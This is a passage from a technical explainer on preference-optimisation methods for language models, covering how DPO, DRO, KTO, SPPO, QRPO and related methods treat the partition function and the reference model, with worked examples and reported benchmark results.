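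Another option is to keep the leftover term and compute it. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats a video as a sequence of frames, each generated from those before it, so two videos also pass through different states. It defines a frame's reward relative to what the reference model would achieve on average from the same point. The preference probability then becomes σ(u − δ), where u is the usual difference in implicit rewards and δ is β times the difference between two sums of KL(π_ref||π), one along each video. The partition functions no longer appear, but δ depends on the pair, so a loss that kept only u would again fit the wrong reward difference.

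## What do methods that score single responses use in place of the partition function?

A thumbs-up from a user, or a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem, scores one response without comparing it with another. Such scores are usually cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. But with only one response in the loss, nothing cancels the β log Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy:

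β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

A natural loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write V(x) for β log Z(x) and minimise the average of

½ (r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

The reward comes with the data, and the two networks supply the log-ratio. Only V(x) is missing.

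An error in V(x) looks like an error in a baseline, which does not change the average policy gradient. That result, however, depends on sampling the responses from the policy in training. If they come from a fixed dataset or an earlier version of the policy, the average gradient of log π(y|x) is no longer zero, and a wrong V(x) changes the solution. Suppose the responses come from a distribution μ and V stays fixed. Richemond and colleagues show that the best policy then satisfies

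β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V(x) − (π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) (V^π(x) − V(x)),

where V^π(x) is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over μ. The last term vanishes if V is correct. Otherwise it differs from response to response, so the implicit reward is no longer the true reward plus a constant.

In the three-response example, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, the correct V is 0.55. The table gives the policies that minimise the loss when responses are sampled from the reference model and V is correct, 0.25 too low or 0.25 too high.

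| V | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Implicit reward of A minus B | Implicit reward of B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.752 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.835 | 0.924 |
| 0.55 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.147 | 0.034 | 1.205 | 1.057 |

With V at 0.30, meeting every target exactly would require probabilities that add up to 1.28. The policy has to fall short, and it does so most on A, whose probability rises the most. Setting V too low therefore shrinks the reward differences unevenly, even though the error is the same for all three responses, and setting V too high stretches them.

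### Learning the missing term

In direct reward optimisation (DRO), Richemond and colleagues train a second network to output V(x) alongside the policy, using the same loss. They prove that the correct policy and the correct V are the only joint minimum if the data cover every response the reference model could give. At that minimum, the policy's implicit reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x), as in DPO.

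A log of thumbs-up clicks falls far short of that condition. If each prompt has only one response, the loss is zero when V(x) equals that response's reward and the policy equals the reference model, so the policy need not learn anything. DRO then works only to the extent that the value network cannot memorise individual prompts and has to predict a typical reward from similar prompts. The experiments used the UltraFeedback dataset, in which several responses could share a prompt, and this makes the task easier.

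One of these experiments tested whether V needs to vary by prompt. A judge model preferred DRO's responses to those of the starting model 76.6% of the time, but only 72.1% when the value network gave one value for a whole batch of prompts. Making the policy and the value function share a network lowered the win rate more, to 55.5%.

*FlowRL* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, also learns log Z(x) with a small network. It trains each response's average log-ratio per token, rather than the total, to match the scaled reward minus log Z(x).

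### Estimating it from samples

Another option is to average exp(r(x,y)/β) over a few responses sampled from the reference model. This works badly when high rewards are rare. Suppose a correct answer to a maths problem gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the reference model answers correctly 10% of the time, and β = 0.1. A correct answer contributes e¹⁰, or 22,026, to the average, and a wrong one contributes 1. The true Z is 2,204 and the true V is 0.770.

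With eight samples, every answer is wrong 43% of the time, and the estimate of V is then 0. If one answer is correct, the estimate is 0.792, and it rises to 1 if all eight are. As with a single sample, the estimate is too low on average.

Z can be far harder to estimate when rewards are graded. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate of Z needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. Most of Z then comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur roughly once in 10²³ samples.

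Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) nevertheless estimate V(x) from samples in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*. Their method, A*-PO, draws eight responses per prompt from the reference model before training. They show that the bias shrinks quickly with more samples as long as the reference model has a reasonable chance of success, and they suggest dropping prompts whose eight answers are all wrong. To get smoother estimates, they compute V with β = 0.5, but they train the policy with β = 0.001. For the 10% prompt, V is 0.247 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001.

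That mismatch does less harm than the table above might suggest. A*-PO samples fresh responses from the current policy for each update, so the baseline argument applies again, at least for the first gradient step on each batch. The error in V then adds noise but doesn't move the optimum. The implicit reward there is still r(x,y) − β log Z(x), where β is the value used in training. When Brantley and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths, A*-PO took 11.0 hours and solved 76.2% of a 500-problem test set, while PPO took 20.5 hours and solved 74.4%.

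### A constant, and a reward that makes it exact

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which does without the estimate. In each round of training, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a small preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. This win rate P, a number between 0 and 1, serves as the reward, and the policy at the start of the round serves as the reference. SPPO sets V to 1/2 for every prompt, so the target for the implicit reward is P − 1/2. A response that wins half the time should keep its probability, and one that wins more often should become more probable.

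An appendix to the paper derives V under two extreme assumptions about preferences. If every preference is a coin flip, V approaches 1/2 as the number of responses grows. If the responses have a strict ranking that judges always follow, the win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and

V = β log(β (e^(1/β) − 1)).

This is 0.54 for β = 1 but 0.993 for β = 0.001, which is about the β used in the experiments. Wu and colleagues chose 1/2 partly because human preferences can be inconsistent. But in the coin-flip case every response has a win rate of 1/2, so the constant is exact only when there are no preferences to learn. Under a strict ranking with β = 0.001, the exact update would raise the probability of only those responses that win more than 99.3% of the time. SPPO's target is to multiply the best response's probability by e⁵⁰⁰, a far larger increase than any response of ordinary length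 can achieve. The shortfall distorts the implicit reward as DRO's formula describes.

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant acts as a baseline and need not be exact, but they list as a limitation that it reduces variance only when it is close to the true V. The baseline argument is weaker here than for A*-PO, because SPPO samples its responses once per round and then takes many steps. Training still worked, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to general instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPPO beat GPT-4 Turbo 28.5% of the time after a correction for length, against 26.4% for the best DPO version.

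The strict-ranking formula would be exact for any reward whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the reference model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues' quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) creates such a reward by replacing a response's score with its quantile, the fraction of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the partition function Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The loss in their code drops the −1, which changes Z by less than one part in 20,000 at β = 0.1.

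At that β, QRPO's implicit reward is the quantile minus 0.77. A response has to score above 77% of the reference model's responses for its probability to rise, and the best response becomes about ten times as likely. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect because it doesn't change their quantiles. The size of the score differences doesn't matter either, so the best response gets a quantile of 1 whether it wins by a little or a lot. QRPO still has sampling error because it estimates each quantile from a limited number of reference responses, but a quantile estimate can't be as far off as an average of exponentials can.

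Tied rewards are a bigger difficulty. If the reward is binary and the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, every wrong answer has a quantile of 0.9 and every correct one a quantile of 1. At β = 0.1, that gap of 0.1 would raise the optimal policy's success rate to only 23%. Matrenok and colleagues calculate Z separately for rewards with few possible values, but this does not change the gap. Their coding experiment used a finer reward, the share of test cases that a program passes. The average pass rate was 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO, and 20.9% for the starting model.

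### KTO's reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on responses that carry only a label, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, according to which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. If ρ is the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and z₀ is the reference point, the default loss is

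1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀)) for a desirable response,

1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ)) for an undesirable one.

The derivation assumes that people judge a response against everything the policy might have written instead. The reference point is therefore the average of ρ over the policy's responses to the prompt, which is KL(π||π_ref) by definition.

This choice would cancel the partition function. At the RLHF optimum, the penalty β KL(π||π_ref) equals the policy's average reward minus β log Z(x). The implicit reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x), so subtracting the penalty from it leaves the reward minus the policy's average reward. In the three-response example, A has an implicit reward of 0.450 and the penalty is 0.192. The difference is 0.258, which is A's true reward of 1 minus the average of 0.742.

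The code uses a different number for z₀ because sampling from the policy during training is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the responses in the current microbatch, the handful of examples that the hardware processes together. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use the result as z₀ for every example in the microbatch. They avoid the matching responses because people often choose those for the dataset for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large log-ratios.

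Unlike a KL divergence, the average over mismatched pairs can be negative, because the policy did not generate those responses for those prompts. The code replaces a negative average with zero. For example, if the mismatched log-ratios are 0.4, −1.2 and 0.2, the average is −0.2, so z₀ is 0.

Training also treats z₀ as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO by saying that a policy that crudely raises the probability of desirable responses also raises the KL term, and so makes no progress. But without a gradient, the KL term cannot directly steer the policy away from such changes and only sets how strongly each example counts. Suppose β = 0.1 and a desirable response has a log-ratio of 20. The slope of the logistic function is 0.105 if z₀ is 0 and 0.25 if z₀ is 20, so the example pushes the policy in the same direction in both cases but more than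 twice as hard in the second.

The KTO paper describes its estimate as biased but convenient, and says that clipping it at zero adds an upward bias but reduces variance. The estimate can also be too low, because the policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely after any prompt, even one those responses do not answer. If the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z₀ to zero to save computation. They add that people's reference points are also biased, since people tend to judge against what they saw recently.

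That defence may be fair as psychology, but it does not make the partition function cancel. The KL divergence differs between prompts, so a single value per microbatch cannot match it for every prompt. Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same partition function for every prompt in the batch.

Even a perfect z₀ would not make KTO's log-ratio a reward in the Bradley–Terry sense. If a fraction q of people call a response desirable, the loss averaged over their labels is q + (1 − 2q) σ(β(ρ − z₀)), which keeps falling as ρ rises whenever q is above one half. Approval rates of 51% and 99% both push the log-ratio up without limit, although 99% does so much faster. Disagreement among labellers therefore affects only how fast KTO's log-ratio moves, whereas in DPO it determines the size of the reward difference. The final log-ratio in KTO reflects the majority's verdict, how long training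 lasted, and the limits that a shared network imposes.

The reference point, z₀, makes some practical difference. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 49.5% without z₀. DPO scored 40.0%, so most of KTO's lead over DPO came from something other than z₀. In the DRO experiments, the judge preferred DRO to KTO 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model. Those figures don't isolate the treatment of Z either, because the researchers had to reduce the dataset's numerical scores to good and bad labels for KTO, which lost information that DRO could use.

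### The mean reward, and the penalty that it adds

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a simpler substitute to train its models Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, according to Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. Training again goes in rounds. The current policy π_t writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the next policy minimises the average of

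½ (log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β)²,

where r̄(x) is the mean reward of π_t's responses to the prompt, estimated from the group. The exact loss would subtract β log Z(x) instead, with π_t as the reference model. For large β the two are close, since β log Z(x) is then roughly the mean reward plus the variance of the rewards divided by 2β. For small β they are far apart. In the earlier example with a binary reward, 10% success and β = 0.1, the mean is 0.1 and β log Z is 0.770.

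The exact update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 10 and of each wrong answer by 0.00045, which raises the success rate from 10% to 99.96%. The mean-reward targets correspond to factors of e⁹, or 8,103, for correct answers and e⁻¹, or 0.37, for wrong ones. With those factors the probabilities would add up to 811, but a language model's probabilities always add up to one. The least-squares fit therefore has factors of 7.46 and 0.28, which raise the success rate to 74.6%.

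Xu and colleagues derive that compromise in general. Let u be log(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)). Minimising the squared error, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives

βu = r(x,y) − r̄(x) − (λ/β) e^u,

where the constraint determines the number λ, which is never negative. This is DRO's equation for a wrong V, with the mean reward as V and π_t as the source of the responses. The 2026 theorem solves it:

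u = (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β − W( (λ/β²) exp((r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β) ).

W is the Lambert W function, where W(z) is the number w for which w e^w = z. The exact update subtracts the same amount, log Z(x), from the scaled reward of every response to a prompt. Here the amount subtracted grows with the reward, so the best responses gain less than they should and the worst lose less than they should.

The same policy also turns out to be the exact solution of a different problem. Xu and colleagues prove that it maximises

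(average of r(x,y) over responses from π) − β KL(π||π_t) − (λ/2β) χ²(π||π_t),

where the chi-squared divergence χ²(π||π_t) is the average of (π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) − 1)² over responses from π_t. Because of the square, large increases in probability are very expensive. Another method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds such a penalty on purpose, whereas here it results from the approximation. It is not small. In the example the KL penalty at the solution is 0.118, and the chi-squared penalty is 0.217.

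Nor does it disappear when developers turn β down. For a binary reward with success rate p, λ/β approaches p(1 − p) as β approaches zero, so the chi-squared penalty remains after the KL penalty has almost gone. The effect on the update depends heavily on how often the model already succeeds. With β = 0.1:

| Success rate before | β log Z | Mean reward | After the exact update | After the mean-reward update |
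|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.540 | 0.01 | 99.55% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.770 | 0.10 | 99.96% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 0.931 | 0.50 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

A second mean-reward update lets the success rate catch up, raising it from 74.6% to above 99.9%, but the log-ratios remain too small. Correct and wrong answers differ in reward by 1, and after one exact update their implicit rewards also differ by 1. After one mean-reward update they differ by 0.33. Measured against the original policy, the difference is 1.10 after two mean-reward updates, whereas two exact updates would give 2. The implicit rewards of a model trained with mean-reward updates therefore rank answers to the same prompt correctly, but the size of the gap between answers depends on how hard the prompt was at each stage of training.

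All of this assumes exact values for π_t's mean reward and partition function. With few samples, the error in the mean-reward update becomes an advantage because it makes the target depend less on how many sampled answers happen to be correct. Suppose a group has 16 responses, the success rate p is 10%, β is 0.1, and the target for each response uses an average over the other 15. For a wrong answer, the target log-ratio with an estimated partition function is 0 if none of the others is correct, −7.3 if one is, and −8.0 if two are. With the mean reward, it is 0, −0.67 and −1.33. When the partition function is estimated, one correct answer among the other 15 therefore changes the target from leaving a wrong response's probability unchanged to making it about 1,500 times smaller. Xu and colleagues find that estimating the partition function becomes reliable only when the number of samples is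 large compared with 1/p, which is hardest to achieve early in training.

They tested the method on competition maths with two open models, sampling 16 responses per prompt and taking 16 gradient steps on each round of responses. The scores below are percentages of AIME problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. GRPO is a widely used policy-gradient method, and GSPO is a variant of it. The on-policy run gathered new responses before every gradient step.

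| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On-policy gradient | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.8 | 37.2 |

The mean-reward method leads GRPO by a large margin on the bigger model. Its differences from the on-policy run and from GSPO on the bigger model are smaller than one problem on a 30-problem exam, but it trained 4.6 times as fast as the on-policy run.

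These rivals differ from the mean-reward method in several ways, but one run isolates the effect of the substitute for the partition function. It kept the same squared loss and replaced the mean reward with an estimate of β log Z from the same samples. Training was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β, while the mean-reward runs stayed stable. Xu and colleagues also recorded the largest falls in probability during training. These falls were smaller with the mean reward and grew as the model became more accurate, as the theorem predicts. The experiments scored answers as 1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, which doubles the reward gap, so a β of 0.1 in the experiments corresponds to 0.05 in the calculations above.

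## What happens when the reference model is not the one the theory assumes?

In the DPO paper's outline, the reference model generates both responses in every pair, and its probabilities form the denominator of the ratio in the implicit reward. In practice, developers usually download public comparisons between responses that other models generated, and use their own SFT model as the reference in the loss.

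With unlimited data and an exact fit, the source of the response pairs would not matter. The identity between reward differences and log-ratios holds for any two responses to a prompt, so the source affects only which comparisons the dataset contains and how often. Changing the reference model in the loss would change the optimal policy, which is that model reweighted by exp(r/β). If the reference in the three-response example gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimal policy would write A 53% of the time instead of 78%, although the implicit rewards of neighbouring responses would still differ by 1.

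### Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first

With finite data, pairs that look nothing like the policy's own responses give little information about how to improve them. Rafailov and colleagues therefore use the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference when they have it. Otherwise they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that, as they did for Anthropic's dialogue data. Of their three tasks, only the one on movie reviews used pairs sampled from the reference model itself. For summaries of Reddit posts, the pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training. The mismatch did no obvious harm there. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

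Fine-tuning the reference model on preferred responses makes the labellers' preferences enter the policy twice, once through the reference and once through DPO. Suppose a model writes both responses in each pair, producing A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Labellers choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with rewards that fall by 1 from A to B and from B to C. The winners are then A, B and C in proportions of 0.645, 0.258 and 0.096. If the new reference copies these proportions perfectly, DPO with β = 1 leads to a policy of 0.857, 0.126 and 0.017, instead of the 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 it would reach with the original model as the reference. The implicit rewards are still 1 apart when computed with the new reference, but the gaps are 1.40 and 1.58 when computed with the model that wrote the pairs.

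### The strength and choice of the reference

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied β while training two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The table below shows the results for the Mistral model. The score is a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the last two columns give the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward and the higher probability, respectively.

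| β | Score | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

Earlier projects had used β = 0.1 for these models. Mistral did better at β = 0.01, but its score fell by almost four points when β was halved to 0.005. Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

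The two accuracy columns differ because the policy starts from the reference's ranking. Call the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one the margin. Then

policy margin = reference margin + (implicit reward gap)/β.

When β is small, a modest reward gap can outweigh the reference model's margin even if that model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. A small β also permits extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, which the penalty on whole responses does not prevent. Liu and colleagues found that, among frequent tokens, the marker that ends a response lost the most probability. At the best β, Mistral's responses were about 75% longer than before training.

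They then replaced the reference with more capable models. Each score below is the best over several values of β.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own SFT model as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar to the model being trained. Mistral-7B-Instruct shares a base model with the Mistral policy, while Tulu 2 was built on an earlier Llama model. Four combinations are weak evidence for a general rule, and Llama 3 helped Tulu 2 even though the two models divide text into different tokens.

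Where the stronger reference helped, the best β was 1, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the models used their own references. At β = 1, the reward gap adds little to the reference's margin, so the loss mostly trains the policy to reproduce the stronger model's margins. The Mistral policy scored 20.3, just below its reference's 20.6. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from imitating the reference rather than from the comparisons.

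### Moving the reference during training

The reference model can also change during training to follow the policy. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) either mixes the policy's parameters into the reference with weight α after every step, or replaces the reference with a copy of the policy every τ steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hybrid for the open-source library TRL that mixes the parameters at fixed intervals.

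The guide says that the KL penalty otherwise grows until it dominates the loss. But DPO's loss has no separate penalty term, and it shrinks as the log-ratio gap grows on a correctly ranked pair. Gorbatovski and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that the logistic loss flattens and loses its curvature as the implicit reward gap grows. They suspect that once training has started to lower the probability of both responses in a pair, the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Resetting the reference brings the gap back to zero and restores the curvature. In their toy problem, run with 100 random seeds, DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO lowered it. With Llama 3 8B, TR-DPO beat DPO by 9.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

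Moving the reference changes what the log-ratio measures. Each replacement starts a new DPO problem from the current policy. If training reached the exact minimum every time, the policy after K rounds would be proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x,y)/β),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a penalty K times weaker. In the three-response example, two rounds would raise the probability of A to 0.919, and the implicit rewards measured from the original reference would be 2 apart instead of 1. Real rounds end before the minimum, so the effective K is unknown. The log-ratio against the original SFT model then has no known scale, while the log-ratio against the latest reference covers only what the policy has learned since the last update.

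### Pairs that the reference ranks the wrong way round

Before training, Liu and colleagues' Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that reference models rarely rank pairs correctly. The paper also calculates an idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a perfectly optimized policy would rank correctly given its reference. This ideal is below 100%, and trained models fall far short of it.

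The reference may rank a pair wrongly because the responses differ in length, not because it tracks quality poorly. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer responses usually have lower values. If both responses average −1 per token and the preferred one is 50 tokens longer, the reference margin is −50.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call a preference pair pessimistic if its reference margin is negative, meaning that the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They tested three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference on UltraFeedback, without correcting the margins for length. Stronger references produced fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic when the reference had already been aligned with SimPO,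 a method whose loss does not use a reference model.

On such pairs, DPO's gradient weakens once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the gradient's weight is σ(−2), or 0.12. If the reference were neutral, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73. Their method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), treats every pessimistic reference as neutral by using the loss

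−log σ( β(policy margin − max(0, reference margin)) ).

The effect depends heavily on β. At β = 0.01, which Yuan and colleagues used in their controlled comparison with DPO, the weights in this example are nearly equal, at 0.495 for DPO and 0.502 for HyPO. Real margins are far larger than the ones in this example. Yang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 47 in the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a reference margin of −47 and a policy margin of −20, DPO's weight is 0.43 and HyPO's is 0.55 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.06 and 0.88 at β = 0.1.

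In the controlled comparison, DPO and HyPO started from the same SFT model, used it as the reference, and shared all other settings. HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly by probability from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its responses won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO's. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses to DPO raised the share only to 56.3%.

The main experiments added a SimPO-aligned reference and a fixed extra margin of 10 to HyPO. The win rates in the table are corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.

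| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | TR-DPO | HyPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 35.2 |

Clipping accounts for about half of HyPO's lead over DPO. The full method gained 8.9 points over DPO on AlpacaEval, averaged across the two Llama models, and clipping alone gained 4.7. However, the instruct version of Llama 3 got worse at school maths. It solved 74.8% of GSM8K's problems before training, 73.5% after DPO and 70.3% after HyPO.

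### Does a misleading reference separate DPO from RLHF?

Such pairs are the basis for Yang and colleagues' claim that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF optimum favours every preferred response. Their theorem, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes this an "if and only if" condition, which every pair must satisfy:

reference margin > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 and a reference margin of −3, the condition fails. The RLHF optimum has a margin of −3 + 1 = −2. Labellers choose the better response 73% of the time, so DPO's average loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1, which also gives a policy margin of −2. The two methods therefore agree on this pair, although the theorem implies that they differ on pairs of this kind.

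The error is in the "only if" half of the proof. It starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the policy margin slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls, but it includes only the comparisons that the better response won. Raising the margin by 0.2 reduces the loss on those comparisons from 0.313 to 0.263, but increases it from 1.313 to 1.463 on the 27% that the other response won, so the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586. Because the loss depends only on the implicit reward gap, the one-sided calculation would show the same fall for a reference margin of +3, where the methods are equivalent according to the theorem. Another equation in the appendix gives DPO's optimal margin as the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β, which is the RLHF margin.

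Yang and colleagues write that DPO's optimum has an infinite margin. That is true if each pair has a single label, but then it is true for every reference model, good or bad. A separate reward model fitted to the same labels would have no finite optimum either. The paper compares DPO trained on one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward.

People may not want the optimum that DPO and RLHF share. In the example, a policy with a margin of −2 produces the worse response 7.4 times as often as the one that 73% of labellers prefer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has the same result and call it the correct trade-off for RLHF's stated objective. A developer who finds it unacceptable can lower β, since the margin is −3 + 1/β and becomes positive when β is below one third.

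The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Reward gaps barely affect that figure. They average 0.20 after division by β, so the average gap is 0.02. If the rewards were on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time at that gap. It seems more likely that the reward scores are on some other scale than that most of the pairs are near ties. Either way, the violation rate is little more than the share of pairs with a negative reference margin.

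### Weak gradients and the constrained method

Yang and colleagues' argument about weak gradients is stronger, because it concerns training that stops early. With one label per pair, DPO should eventually push every margin above zero. In the example, however, the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of −2 and 0.05 at zero. A policy can therefore improve on the reference but still rank the pair wrongly for a long time.

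To test this, they deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO on the remaining pairs. The share of pairs in the wrongly ranked region rose at first, and under DPO many pairs stayed there. DPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% from the same starting points.

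CPO adds γ times the average policy margin on the dataset to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy directly for ranking pairs correctly. The resulting loss is

−log σ( β(policy margin − reference margin) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

In the exact derivation, the last term contains the optimal policy's probabilities, which Yang and colleagues replace with the reference model's. They prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal margin positive on every pair. If the reference model gives the two responses in the example probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2, the sum in brackets is 105, and any γ above 0.019 is enough.

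Whole responses have much smaller probabilities. A reference margin of −47 means the preferred response has a probability below e⁻⁴⁷, so the last term exceeds 6 × 10¹⁹ at the paper's setting of γ = 0.25. Taken literally, the formula would give practically every pair a gradient weight of 1, regardless of what the policy had learned or the exact value of γ. But the win rate varied with γ, from 26.3% at 0.15 to 34.0% at 0.25, which suggests the code rescales the probabilities. The experiments are therefore better evidence for adding a margin than for adding this particular margin. CPO had a smaller advantage over DPO when the reference was undamaged, scoring 26.6% against 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.6% against 28.9% on Arena-Hard.

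### What clipping does to the implicit reward

Yang and colleagues also derive a variant, E-CPOC, that requires every policy margin to reach a threshold c. They did not test it, but Yuan and colleagues in effect did. Without smoothing, E-CPOC replaces the reference margin with

reference margin + max(0, c − reference margin) = max(reference margin, c),

which is HyPO's clipped margin when c is zero. The smoothed versions of the two losses are identical as well. Yang and colleagues did run a clipped reference as a baseline for CPO, and it scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2 to CPO's 34.0%. The same judge scored DPO only with the deliberately damaged references, so this test does not show whether clipping helped.

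Clipping improves the ranking but makes the implicit reward less accurate. In the example, the clipped reference margin is 0. If it stays at 0 in every comparison of the pair, the loss is lowest at a policy margin of 1, since labellers still choose the better response 73% of the time. The log-ratios still use the true reference margin of −3, so the implicit reward gap is 1 − (−3) = 4.

| Objective, with β = 1 | Policy margin | Implicit reward gap | Preference rate implied by the gap |
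|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or DPO | −2 | 1 | 73% |
| RLHF with margins of at least 0 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Clipped reference margin | 1 | 4 | 98% |

E-CPOC assumes the worst case, a reward gap of zero, so that it doesn't need to know the true gap. This makes the clipped loss stricter than the constraint requires. Yang and colleagues call the method equivalent to constrained RLHF, but their proof shows only that its margin is at least as large.

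HyPO's code clips each labelled example separately, which makes the distortion harder to undo. When a labeller chooses the other response, the reference margin is +3 and is not clipped. With this per-example clipping, the loss is lowest at a policy margin of 0.58, with an implicit reward gap of 3.58. If labellers were evenly split, DPO would leave the margin at −3 and the implicit reward gap at zero. HyPO would move the margin to −1.5, and the log-ratios would imply an 82% preference for the response that was less likely under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping may amplify the error when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

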